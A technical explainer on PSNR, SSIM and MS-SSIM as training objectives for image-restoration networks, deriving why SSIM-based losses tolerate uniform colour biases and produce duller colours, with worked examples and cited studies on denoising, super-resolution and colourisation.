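# PSNR, SSIM and MS-SSIM as training objectives for image restoration: why good scores can come with wrong colours

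## Image restoration, training objectives and colour

Image restoration is the recovery of a clean image from a noisy, blurred, compressed or low-resolution one. Photography, medical imaging and satellite observation all depend on it, and most restoration now uses neural networks. Engineers train and compare these networks using formulas that measure how far an output differs from an undamaged original, the reference image. Three such formulas are the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared difference between pixel values falls; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern; and multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM), which repeats the comparison at several resolutions. All three are substitutes for human judgement of image quality, and they can fail. A network trained on SSIM or MS-SSIM may return an image with crisp edges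 and clean textures but visibly duller colours than the original.

### What restoration has to recover

Denoising removes the random variation that a sensor adds to pixel values, most noticeably in poor light. Demosaicking fills in the missing colours of a raw photograph, because each point on a typical camera sensor records only red, green or blue light. Super-resolution makes a larger image with fine detail from a small one. Compression artefact removal repairs the blocky patches and the ripples around edges that appear in heavily compressed JPEG files.

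*MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the damaged image in all these tasks as the original after some combination of blurring, shrinking and added noise, and the combination determines the task. Restoration has to reverse this process, which loses information. Suppose that shrinking an image replaces every block of four pixels with their average. A smooth patch with values 100, 100, 100 and 100 and a striped one with values 80, 120, 80 and 120 both become a single pixel of 100. The losses are larger in practice. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which the input had one pixel for every sixteen in the reference. (NTIRE, short for New Trends in Image Restoration and Enhancement, is a workshop that runs yearly competitions.) Mathematicians call this kind of problem ill-posed,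 meaning here that many clean images fit one damaged input. A network chooses among them using regularities in its training photographs.

In the same small example, the input still contains the average of the block. Noise that is as often positive as negative also leaves the average of a large patch roughly unchanged. So the input usually holds good evidence of a region's overall colour, even where its texture has gone. Clipped highlights and very heavy compression are exceptions. Otherwise, missing information is a poor explanation for a restored sky that is greyer than the real one, and it makes sense to suspect the way the network was trained.

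### Training by gradient

A photograph that was noisy from the start has no clean version to compare it with, so researchers usually take clean photographs and damage them. In *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) added simulated sensor noise to 700 colour photographs to train one network, and saved the photographs as low-quality JPEG files for another task. The method has hardly changed since. *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants received more than 85,000 clean images and added strong random noise to them at one fixed level.

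A restoration network is a long calculation that turns the pixel values of an input into the pixel values of an output, with adjustable numbers, called weights, at every stage. An early super-resolution network, from Dong, Loy and colleagues (2015), in *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks*, had three layers and about 8,000 adjustable numbers in its basic version. Training repeats one cycle. The network processes a damaged image; a loss function condenses the difference between the output and the reference into a single number; and a procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how fast that number would change if the weight changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Each weight $w$ then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

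$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is tiny (0.0001 in the first two layers of Dong and colleagues' network), and the cycle runs a very large number of times.

For what follows, the important thing is how the gradient breaks down. Writing $x(p)$ for the output value at pixel $p$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x(p)} \cdot \frac{\partial x(p)}{\partial w}$$

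The second factor describes only the network. The reference image enters only through the first factor, the sensitivity of the loss to each output pixel. An error that can grow or shrink with little effect on the loss therefore produces almost no correction, even if it is obvious to a viewer. Zhao and colleagues call the loss the effective driver of a network's learning and complain that the field had paid it little attention. Nearly everyone used the mean squared error (MSE, or ℓ2), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. It had good mathematical properties, and it was the only loss that Caffe, a popular software package, offered for this sort of task.

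The method also works with any other loss whose gradient can be computed. Dong and colleagues pointed out that a network could adapt to a better model of perception if one were available. SSIM and MS-SSIM were obvious candidates because both were well established and differentiable.

### Goal, loss and score

It helps to keep apart what the engineer wants, what the training minimises and what the published table reports.

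The goal of image restoration is an image that a viewer accepts as right. Zhao and colleagues define restoration slightly differently, as processing whose output appeals to a human observer. Appeal is a looser standard, since many people like a sky bluer than it was. Neither goal has a gradient, and no panel of viewers could inspect every output of a training run, so training instead optimises a loss, which is a measurable proxy for the goal. After training, researchers run the network on images kept out of the training set and use a formula again to score the results against their references.

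The same formula can serve as both training objective and evaluation score. Dong and colleagues trained on MSE, which favours a high PSNR, and then reported PSNR along with SSIM, MS-SSIM and three other measures. *Beyond Uniform Restoration* (2026) uses SSIM as one of its two reported scores and as one term of the training loss, alongside the mean absolute difference between pixel values (ℓ1) and a comparison of features from a pre-trained network. A high SSIM from a network trained this way shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that a viewer would approve, because the network was trained to raise that score.

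The choice of score can greatly change how restoration networks rank. Chen and colleagues report a contest that ranked the same 31 teams twice, once by PSNR and once by a "perceptual score" that adds up six other computed measures. One team won both rankings, but the runner-up on the perceptual score was 25th by PSNR, and the team in last place by PSNR came fifth on the perceptual score. No viewers took part in either ranking, so the results do not show which list people would prefer, but at least one of the lists must be a poor guide to human preference for some of these networks.

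A similar trade-off can appear within a single network. *FIRM* (2026) presents a restoration method that refines its output over a variable number of steps. Without retraining, fewer steps give better PSNR and SSIM, while more steps give a better result on LPIPS, a score that compares images by the internal responses of a network trained for other visual tasks. Competition on PSNR has also become very close. The top four teams in the contest that Paudel and colleagues describe finished within 0.03 decibels of each other, a difference of less than one per cent in squared error. A viewer probably could not tell those four apart by that difference alone.

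### Colour as numbers

A digital colour image usually stores three numbers per pixel, one each for the red, green and blue (RGB) channels. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 to 255. Three zeros make black, three 255s make white, and three equal values in between make grey. A colour looks dull when its three values are close together.

Software can also convert the three channels into one brightness signal, luma (Y), and two colour-difference signals, chroma (Cb and Cr), which record how far blue and red depart from luma. Luma is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue channels, with weights that reflect how much each contributes to perceived brightness (about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11 in one common standard). Image and video formats use this split because the eye resolves fine detail better in brightness than in colour, so chroma needs less storage.

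Colour can change visibly while luma stays the same. Suppose a network restores a patch of sky with the RGB values 110, 160 and 230 as 120, 160 and 204. The blue is visibly greyer, but both patches have a luma of 153, so a formula applied to luma alone would give the same result for both. The error is a uniform bias in each channel, meaning that the same amount is added to or taken from every pixel of a region. Here red rises by 10 and blue falls by 26, which produces a colour shift (a visible change of hue, saturation or brightness across the region) but leaves the edges and clouds in place.

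Equal numerical differences are not equally visible either. According to Weber's law, the smallest change in light that a person can notice is roughly proportional to the light already there, so a given change is easier to see in shadow than in a highlight. The usual encoding of pixel values compensates for only part of this. *Image metrics*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about differences between colours and recommends measuring errors in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal perceived differences. Texture also hides errors, whereas the eye is more sensitive to variations of brightness and colour in smooth areas, as Zhao and colleagues note. Wrong colours are therefore most noticeable in areas such as skies, walls and skin.

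### Human ratings and the case for SSIM

To test whether a formula tracks human judgement, researchers collect viewers' judgements of images. In a rating test, viewers mark each image on a scale, often with five grades from "bad" to "excellent", and the average of their marks is the mean opinion score. In a paired comparison, viewers look at two versions and pick the better one. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes standard procedures. Its *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) covers both methods, as well as ratings of how far a copy has deteriorated from its original. The ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) calls for at least 15 observers in most cases, tests of their eyesight and colour vision beforehand, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for every mean score. It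 also warns against reading most such scores as absolute values, because they vary with the range of images in the session.

The choice between these methods matters for colour. A viewer who sees a restored photograph on its own can check the sky only against memory and expectation, and may not notice a mild loss of saturation. With the reference alongside, the same loss can be obvious.

SSIM was developed because pixel error predicted people's ratings of image quality poorly. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) made five distorted versions of a photograph of a boat, all adjusted to have nearly the same MSE. They increased the contrast in one, shifted the overall brightness in another, and degraded the others with JPEG compression, blur, and scattered black and white specks. The versions differed drastically in visible quality, and the blurred and compressed ones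 looked far worse than the one with extra contrast.

Wang and colleagues explained this by supposing that human vision is highly adapted to extracting structure from a scene. The shapes of objects do not depend on the lighting, so a quality measure should separate changes in illumination from changes in structure. A simple adjustment can almost entirely undo a brightness shift or extra contrast, but blur permanently destroys detail. On SSIM, which is based on this view, the brightness-shifted boat scored 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71, where 1 means identical.

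They then tested the index on 344 compressed versions of 29 colour photographs, each rated by 13 to 25 people, mostly male college students. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and the two other models tested on every criterion. This is good evidence, but only for a narrow purpose. The calculation used only the luminance of each image. Adding the colour components made no significant difference on this collection, but Wang and colleagues cautioned that this would not hold for colour images in general. Compression mostly damages detail, so colour errors had little chance to affect the results. The images also came from ordinary compression software, not from a network trained to maximise SSIM.

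Zhao and colleagues found that SSIM and MS-SSIM are by design not very sensitive to uniform biases, and that networks trained on them can change an image's brightness or shift its colours, typically towards duller ones. They also noted that both formulas were designed for greyscale images. In greyscale, SSIM agreed with viewers better than pixel error did, largely because it tolerates small overall shifts. In a colour image, the three channels can shift by different amounts, so the same tolerance allows colour errors such as a sky of the wrong blue.

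## What PSNR rewards

A uniform bias barely lowers SSIM, but it can lower PSNR a great deal. PSNR is a rescaled version of the mean squared error. For an output $x$ and a reference $y$, each with $N$ pixel values across all three colour channels,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where 255 is the largest value in the 8-bit format. An MSE of 65, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 levels, gives 30 decibels, and a tenth of that MSE gives 40. *Image metrics* puts decent results in compression and denoising roughly within this range. Halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels.

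For a given reference, PSNR and mean squared error always rank outputs in the same order. Over a whole test set, their rankings can differ slightly, because researchers usually average the PSNR of the separate images, and the logarithm gives extra weight to images that a network restores almost perfectly.

### The cost of a uniform bias

A little algebra shows how MSE responds to a colour shift. Take one channel of a small patch with $N$ pixels. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the mean values of the output and the reference, and $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ their variances (the average squared distance from the mean). The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is high when the two patches are lighter and darker in the same places. The error at each pixel has one part that the whole patch shares and one part that varies from pixel to pixel:

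$$x_i - y_i = (\mu_x-\mu_y) + \big[(x_i-\mu_x)-(y_i-\mu_y)\big]$$

The part in square brackets averages to zero over the patch, so the cross term vanishes when we square both sides and take the average. What remains is

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_x-\mu_y)^2 + \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}$$

(This is exact if the variances and the covariance divide by $N$. Wang and colleagues divide by $N-1$ in defining SSIM, which makes little difference in a window of a hundred pixels or so.)

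Adding the same amount $b$ to every pixel changes only the first term. If the patch was otherwise correct, its MSE rises from zero to $b^2$. A bias of 20 levels therefore raises the MSE to 400, whether the patch is a dark wall, a bright cloud or a brick pattern. The greyed sky in the previous section had errors of 10 in red, 0 in green and −26 in blue. Those errors give an MSE of 259 and a PSNR of 24 decibels for that region, even if every cloud is perfect.

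The bias also produces a strong training signal. The derivative of the MSE with respect to one pixel value is $2(x_i-y_i)/N$, so under a uniform bias the gradient corrects every pixel in the region in the same direction. Even small biases affect PSNR. If a network reaches 30 decibels with a bias of 3 levels in every channel, the bias contributes 9 of the total MSE of 65. Removing it would gain about 0.65 decibels, more than twenty times the gap between the top four teams in the 2026 denoising contest.

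### Equal error, different appearance

PSNR penalises every bias, but the penalty does not measure how bad the bias looks. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list four assumptions behind the formula: that image quality does not depend on the arrangement of the pixels, on any relation between the error and the underlying image, or on the sign of the error, and that every pixel counts equally. They argue that none of these holds even roughly for human vision.

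The test of the third assumption is the most useful one here. It compares two altered versions of a greyscale picture, one with 20 levels added to every pixel and one with each pixel moved up or down by 20 at random. Both versions have an MSE of 400. In the brightened picture, all of the error comes from the difference in means. In the other, the random changes roughly cancel in the mean, so the error comes from the variation terms, and a viewer sees heavy grain. SSIM was 0.98 for the brightened picture and 0.40 for the grainy one.

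Squaring also removes the sign of the error in each colour channel. If a grey patch has the values 128, 128 and 128, an output of 138, 138 and 138 is a slightly lighter grey, while 138, 118 and 138 is tinged with purple. Both outputs have an MSE of 100.

Wang and Bovik also treat an image with $N$ pixel values as a point in $N$-dimensional space, where all distorted versions with the same MSE lie on a sphere around the reference. They started from a randomly distorted version and moved it across this sphere in small steps, raising SSIM in one run and lowering it in another. The resulting images had the same MSE but differed enormously in visible quality. This is better evidence than a few hand-picked distortions, although they used SSIM to guide the search and the article doesn't report results from a panel of viewers for these images.

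Errors can also be large where a viewer sees almost nothing wrong. When Wang and Bovik slightly shifted, zoomed or rotated a portrait of Einstein, its MSE rose to between 577 and 873. Blurring and heavy JPEG compression visibly damaged the portrait but raised its MSE to only about 308.

### The average of all plausible answers

Training on MSE has a further effect when the input leaves the answer open. Let $Y$ be the true value of a pixel, which the network cannot know exactly, and $z$ the value it outputs. Averaged over everything that $Y$ might be, given the input,

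$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Y)^2\big] = (z-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

The network controls only the first term, which is zero when $z$ equals $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The best output is therefore the average of the plausible answers, weighted by their probability. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) states the same result for whole images and calls it well known. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noise2Noise* that a sufficiently flexible network can solve this problem separately for each input, so its best output is the average of the plausible answers for that input.

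Suppose a patch is equally likely to be red, with the values (200, 40, 40), or green, with the values (40, 200, 40). The average is (120, 120, 40), an olive that is never correct. It misses by 80 in two channels whichever colour is true, so its expected MSE is (80² + 80²)/3, or about 4,267. A network that always outputs red is exactly right half the time and misses by 160 in two channels the other half, so its expected MSE is half of (160² + 160²)/3, or about 8,533. Converting these expected errors to PSNR gives olive an advantage of about 3 decibels. If blue, with the values (40, 40, 200), is a third equally likely colour, the output with the lowest expected MSE is about (93, 93, 93), which is grey.

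Averaging in this way can never make colours more vivid. In a space with two colour-difference axes, such as Cb and Cr, saturation is roughly the distance from the central grey point. The average of several plausible colours is no farther from grey than those colours are on average, and it is closer whenever their hues differ.

The same argument explains blur when the position of an edge is uncertain. Suppose an edge between a dark area of 40 and a light area of 200 is equally likely to lie at any of four neighbouring positions. Averaging the four possible images gives the five pixels around the edge values of 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200, so the edge is blurred into a ramp.

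Texture also loses contrast. If the output and the true patch have the same mean and a correlation of $\rho$, the MSE is $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\rho\sigma_x\sigma_y$, where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the output and the true patch. This is smallest at $\sigma_x=\rho\sigma_y$, so a network that can only achieve a correlation of 0.5 minimises MSE by halving the contrast. At full contrast, its MSE would be no lower than that of a flat patch.

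The average can be blurred or grey, depending on what the input leaves undetermined. In the super-resolution example of the previous section, the smooth and striped candidates both have a mean of 100, so their average does too, and only the stripes fade. The same holds in each colour channel. An ideal network trained on MSE should therefore return a blurred image with about the right regional colours when the input contains good evidence of them. When that evidence is missing, the colours may be wrong as well.

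### Grey skies in automatic colourisation

Automatic colourisation adds colour to a greyscale photograph, which contains no direct colour measurements. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) trained networks on 1.3 million photographs to predict the two colour channels of CIELAB from its lightness channel. They argued that squared error favours greyish results because many objects have several plausible colours. For example, an apple may be red, green or yellow.

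"Colorful Image Colorization" divided the range of colours into 313 bins and trained a network to predict a probability for every bin at each pixel, rather than a single colour. Averaging the colours, weighted by these probabilities, gave a desaturated picture with an unnatural sepia tone. Taking the most probable colour at each pixel gave vibrant but sometimes inconsistent results, such as red splotches on a bus. The predictions were identical in both cases, so the averaging alone made the picture duller. The final method used a compromise between averaging and taking the most probable colour. It also gave rare colours more weight in training, because dull pixels from clouds, pavements and walls vastly outnumber vivid ones in photographs.

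Zhang and colleagues then showed people the real photograph and a recoloured version, each for one second, and asked which had the fake colours. Forty people judged each method. Perfect colourisation would fool them half the time. The table lists these results alongside a pixel-based accuracy measure, which counts the predicted colours that fall within a given distance of the true ones and combines the counts over a range of distances.

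| Method | Trials in which viewers were wrong | Pixel-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 21.2% | 91.2% |
| Squared error, starting from the final method's network | 23.9% | 91.5% |
| Colour bins, no extra weight for rare colours | 25.2% | 91.6% |
| Final method, with extra weight for rare colours | 32.3% | 89.5% |
| Grey everywhere | not tested | 89.1% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so the advantage of colour bins without the extra weight could be due to chance. The final method did clearly better with viewers than squared error did, but its pixel-based accuracy was lower and barely above an entirely grey image's. The test measured whether colours looked real rather than whether they matched the original. For some images, people chose the recoloured version as the real one more than half the time, partly because the original had a poor white balance.

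Later results only partly support the averaging argument. *Deep auxiliary learning for visual localization using colorization task* (2021) reports that a network trained to predict colour values directly was mostly accurate but made its main errors in areas without a fixed colour, such as sky, and attributes them to averaging. In *Analysis of Different Losses for Deep Learning Image Colorization* (2022), Ballester, Bugeau and colleagues trained one network design on five different losses and tested it on about 40,000 photographs. In their CIELAB comparison, training on squared error gave a PSNR of 22.33 decibels, ℓ1 gave 22.30, and LPIPS, which compares internal network responses, gave 22.47. In theory, no other loss should give a higher PSNR than squared error. The gap is small, about 3 per cent in MSE, and Ballester and colleagues think such differences could lie within the margin of error.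 Still, the averaging argument describes the ideal optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

Their example images did look more colourful with LPIPS, and also with an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell real images from generated ones. But the adversarial loss sometimes produced unrealistic colours, and squared error gave vivid results for some flowers and vegetables. These were the researchers' own impressions of selected pictures. *Language-based Image Colorization* (2025), a benchmark, found that older convolutional networks gave undersaturated results and that newer transformer-based ones also had difficulty reaching high saturation. The methods it compares differ in much more than their losses, so these results cannot show that squared error is the cause.

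### The case for PSNR

Averaging the possible answers is harmful only when they differ in something worth keeping. According to *Adversarial training for predictive tasks* (2020), a squared or absolute loss tends to blur answers that have different structures, but when the answers differ only by noise that averages to zero, the same tendency removes the noise.

If squared error recovers only the average, a noisy target will work as well as a clean one, provided the noise averages to zero. Lehtinen and colleagues used this to train a denoising network on pairs of noisy images, with no clean references. It reached a PSNR of 31.61 decibels, compared with 31.63 when trained with clean references. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) notes that most of its methods for training without clean references are designed to approximate squared error, which expands into simple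 terms in a way that ℓ1 does not.

Wang and Bovik criticise MSE but also list many reasons to use it. It has no settings to choose and needs very little computation. It is convex and differentiable in the pixel values, so its gradient is simple and it has no false minima there, though this convexity does not generally extend to the network's weights. When an image contains independent errors with zero mean, their MSEs add. Decades of published results also make comparison easy. Wang and Bovik advise against abandoning MSE and would rather see new methods judged by several measures.

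The strongest argument for PSNR on colour is that the MSE, from which it is calculated, includes a term for the difference between the two images' means. Adding 40 to the blue channel alone changes the colour of everything in an image, and an engineer would want a large penalty for that. *SSIM against MSE*, an interactive teaching page, treats the term as a defect, which is fair for greyscale pictures, where adding 40 to every pixel gives an MSE of 1,600 even though the picture is only brighter. Another advantage is that correcting the mean never conflicts with improving the texture, because the MSE is the sum of separate terms for the two. PSNR is a crude measure of how visible a colour error is, but it penalises any colour shift if it is calculated over all three channels.

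### Absolute error and the median

The usual alternative among simple pixel losses is ℓ1, the mean absolute difference:

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y_i|$$

When the true value is uncertain, the output that minimises expected ℓ1 error is the median of the plausible values. In the red-or-green example with equal odds, the olive average and both pure colours have the same expected ℓ1 error, about 53. If red has a probability of 60 per cent, the median is the full red (200, 40, 40), while the mixture (136, 104, 40) still minimises expected squared error.

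ℓ1 can still give the wrong colour. If red, green and blue are equally likely, each channel could be 200, 40 or 40. The median is 40 in every channel, so the result is dark grey. *DeepHist* (2020) cites the same problem in pix2pix, an earlier system for translating one kind of image into another, where ℓ1 tended to give greyish or brownish colours when several colours were plausible.

Lehtinen and colleagues showed the difference between the mean and the median by replacing some of the pixels in both the inputs and the training targets with random colours, whose average is mid-grey. Networks trained on squared error produced images that shifted heavily towards grey. With ℓ1, the results stayed good as long as fewer than half the pixels were random. Above half, dark and bright areas turned greyer too.

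ℓ1 also treats a uniform bias differently. On an otherwise perfect patch, a bias of $b$ costs $|b|$ regardless of brightness or texture. If the patch has other errors, the cost no longer separates so cleanly. Suppose half the pixels are 10 too high and half 10 too low, and a bias of 3 is added. The errors become 13 and −7, whose average size is still 10, so ℓ1 does not change at all, whereas MSE rises from 100 to 109. Real errors usually cluster around zero, where a bias does raise ℓ1, but the guarantee is weaker than with squared error.

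The gradient of ℓ1 has the same size for every error, however small, while the gradient of MSE shrinks with the error. The constant gradient may help in flat areas, where Zhao and colleagues saw blotches from networks trained on MSE. It also stops a few very large errors from dominating training.

In ordinary denoising, the two losses give similar results. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Noise2Noise Revisited* that their ideal outputs are the same when the plausible answers are spread symmetrically around their mean, and nearly the same when the answers are close together. When they trained the same network on noisy pairs with each loss, ℓ1 scored at most 0.8 decibels higher in PSNR on artificial noise, which they attribute mainly to its steadier gradients. Training on real noisy pairs instead of artificial noise made a much larger difference, raising PSNR by about 8 decibels on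 photographs with real camera noise.

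## What SSIM and multi-scale SSIM reward

PSNR and ℓ1 measure the differences between corresponding pixels. SSIM compares the average, contrast and pattern of the small area around each point. Only the comparison of averages responds to a uniform bias, and it responds very weakly in bright areas.

### From a window to a score

Wang and colleagues place an 11 × 11 pixel window over the same spot in both images. The pixel weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so most of the weight lies within three pixels of the centre. An earlier version used 8 × 8 windows with equal weights, which left blocky patterns in the map of local scores. The windows are small because image content and damage both vary from place to place, and because the eye sees only a small area sharply at any moment.

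For the output $x$ and the reference $y$, the program calculates weighted versions of the mean, variance and covariance:

$$\mu_x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad \sigma_x^2=\sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu_x)^2,\qquad \sigma_{xy}=\sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu_x)(y_i-\mu_y)$$

and $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$ in the same way. It then forms three factors:

$$l=\frac{C_1+2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\qquad c=\frac{C_2+2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

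The factor $l$ compares the means of the two patches, and $c$ compares their standard deviations, which measure contrast. The factor $s$ is almost the correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the patches get lighter and darker together, and close to −1 when light and dark are swapped.

The constants prevent division by values near zero in black or flat areas. For 8-bit images, $C_1=(0.01\times255)^2\approx6.5$, $C_2=(0.03\times255)^2\approx58.5$ and $C_3=C_2/2$. A predecessor of SSIM without these constants was unstable in flat areas. Wang and colleagues call the values 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary and report that changing them barely affected the results.

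Multiplying the three factors gives SSIM. Because $C_3$ is half of $C_2$, the numerator of $c$ is exactly twice the denominator of $s$, and the product simplifies to two factors:

$$\text{SSIM}=\underbrace{\;l\;}_{\text{luminance term}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}}_{\text{contrast-structure term}}$$

The program repeats this calculation at every window position and averages the results into one score for the image. The name "luminance term" comes from greyscale images. For a single colour channel, the term compares that channel's local means.

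### A sky of the wrong blue

Adding the same amount $b$ to every pixel in the window raises $\mu_x$ by $b$ but leaves each pixel's distance from the mean as it was. If the patch was otherwise correct, $\sigma_x^2$, $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ are all equal, so the contrast-structure term has the same numerator and denominator. It equals exactly 1, whatever the size of the bias, unless some pixels hit the limits of 0 or 255. The whole penalty comes from the luminance term:

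$$1-l=\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}$$

The numerator is the squared bias, the same quantity that enters the MSE. SSIM divides it by roughly twice the squared brightness.

Suppose a network restores a flat patch of sky with RGB values 120, 170 and 230 as 140, 170 and 210, a noticeably greyer blue. Suppose also that a program calculates SSIM for each channel and averages the three results, one of several conventions for colour images.

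| Channel | Reference | Output | Squared error | Luminance term | Contrast-structure term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 120 | 140 | 400 | 0.988 | 1 |
| Green | 170 | 170 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 230 | 210 | 400 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Average | | | 267 | 0.995 | 1 |

The MSE of 267 corresponds to a PSNR of 23.9 decibels, which is poor, but the SSIM of 0.995 is nearly perfect. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) states that a value of 0.99 or more generally indicates that two images are indistinguishable.

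Now suppose the network gets the average colour right but leaves random noise with the same MSE, spread evenly over the three channels. PSNR is again 23.9 decibels. The reference patch is flat, so its variance and the covariance are zero, and the contrast-structure term falls to about 58.5/(267 + 58.5), or 0.18. (If the noise affected only red and blue, with an MSE of 400 in each, the average over the three channels would be about 0.42.) A viewer might well prefer the wrong blue to heavy grain, so SSIM may rank the two correctly. But the wrong blue already scores 0.995, so correcting it can raise the score by only 0.005.

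The contrast-structure term stays at 1 only inside the affected region. A window on the border between the sky and a correctly restored roof contains pixels with and without the bias, so the contrast changes there. Similarly, if a network makes both red petals and green leaves greyer, the differences between them shrink in each channel, and windows containing both score lower. Large, smooth areas have few such borders for their size.

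### The same error at different brightness

A bias of 20 levels always adds 400 to the MSE of a channel. Its effect on SSIM depends on where it starts.

| Change in one channel | Loss of SSIM in that channel |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.98 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.20 |
| 60 to 80 | 0.040 |
| 120 to 140 | 0.012 |
| 230 to 210 | 0.004 |

This follows from the denominator. If the output's mean is $(1+R)$ times the reference's and $C_1$ is negligible, the loss is $R^2/[1+(1+R)^2]$, so only the relative change $R$ matters. A 10 per cent increase gives a loss of about 0.0045 at any level well above black. Wang and colleagues describe this as qualitatively consistent with Weber's law. In a later chapter, *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment* (2005), Wang, Bovik and Sheikh add that the luminance term also assigns a value to changes far above the threshold of visibility, which the law does not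 cover.

The appeal to Weber's law has two problems. First, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that the law describes how visible something is against its background within one scene, whereas SSIM compares the same place in two separate images. Second, pixel values are not proportional to the amount of light. The usual encoding gives dark tones more of the available levels, so equal steps in pixel value look more nearly equal than equal steps in physical light would. The luminance term then discounts differences in bright areas a second time. With a typical encoding exponent of 2.4, the fall from 230 to 210 in the example removes about a fifth of the blue light.

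SSIM protects bright, pale colours least. If a pale blue sky with RGB values of 180, 210 and 240 is restored as a grey of 210, 210 and 210, it loses all its colour. PSNR is only 20.3 decibels, but per-channel SSIM is still 0.993.

In deeply saturated colours, SSIM penalises errors in the dark channels heavily and errors in the bright ones very little. If a red flower with the values 230, 20 and 20 becomes 210, 20 and 20, per-channel SSIM falls by 0.0014. If it becomes 230, 40 and 40, SSIM falls by 0.13, almost a hundred times as much. Training a network on this score therefore strongly discourages it from adding grey to the flower by raising the dark channels, but does little to preserve the strength of the red.

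### Two squared errors, each on its own scale

The contrast-structure term can also be written as 1 minus a squared error:

$$1-cs=\frac{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The numerator is the MSE minus the squared difference in means, so SSIM contains the same two errors as MSE. MSE adds them, whereas SSIM first divides the error in the mean by the squared brightness and the error in the pattern by the local variance.

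Because of these different divisors, SSIM penalises some errors far more than others. In a flat area at level 230, it divides a small squared bias by about 106,000 and a small squared noise error by about 59, so the noise lowers SSIM about 1,800 times as much as a squared bias of equal size. Faint noise with a standard deviation of one level lowers SSIM about as much as darkening the whole area by 39 levels, from 230 to 191. In a textured area with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the ratio is still about 120, whereas with MSE it is always 1.

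The size of the colour penalty relative to the noise penalty matters more for training than its absolute size. Larger steps can compensate for a loss that is small overall, but no step size changes how much removing a little noise lowers the loss compared with correcting a colour.

The product form weakens the correction further, because the gain from a better mean is the improvement in the luminance term multiplied by the contrast-structure term. In the noisy sky above, where the contrast-structure term is 0.18, correcting a colour error would bring less than a fifth of the gain it would bring if that term were 1. If the pattern is wrong enough to make the term negative, a better mean lowers the local score. With MSE, the gain from correcting the mean doesn't depend on the texture.

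The original SSIM paper includes a search at constant MSE, similar to the later one by Wang and Bovik. Starting from a noisy image with an MSE of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30, the search could raise SSIM to 0.93 or lower it to −0.54. The image with the highest SSIM preserved local structures very well, so most of its large error must have been in local brightness and contrast, where SSIM imposes smaller penalties.

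### How closely SSIM follows MSE

If the means agree, the luminance term is 1. Leaving out the small constants then gives $1-\text{SSIM}=\text{MSE}/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)$. Horé and Ziou (2010), in *Image quality metrics*, turned this into a direct link with PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{2\sigma_{xy}}+10\log_{10}\frac{\text{SSIM}}{1-\text{SSIM}}$$

To justify setting the luminance term to 1, Horé and Ziou applied blur, random noise and two kinds of compression to greyscale versions of photographs from the Kodak collection, a standard test set. The term stayed above 0.991. For a fixed covariance, PSNR rises with SSIM, almost in a straight line between SSIM values of 0.2 and 0.8. They conclude that each score can be predicted from the other. But the prediction also depends on the covariance, which varies with the picture and the damage, so the same SSIM can go with different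 PSNR values.

Dosselmann and Yang (2009), in *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. For each of 15 well-known test pictures, they made five sets of ten damaged versions and ranked every set by SSIM and by MSE. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.91 over the 75 sets and ranged from 0.64 to 1. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the damage varied so much in severity. Compression, for example, ranged from 5 to 99 per cent, and almost any sensible score would rank those extremes correctly.

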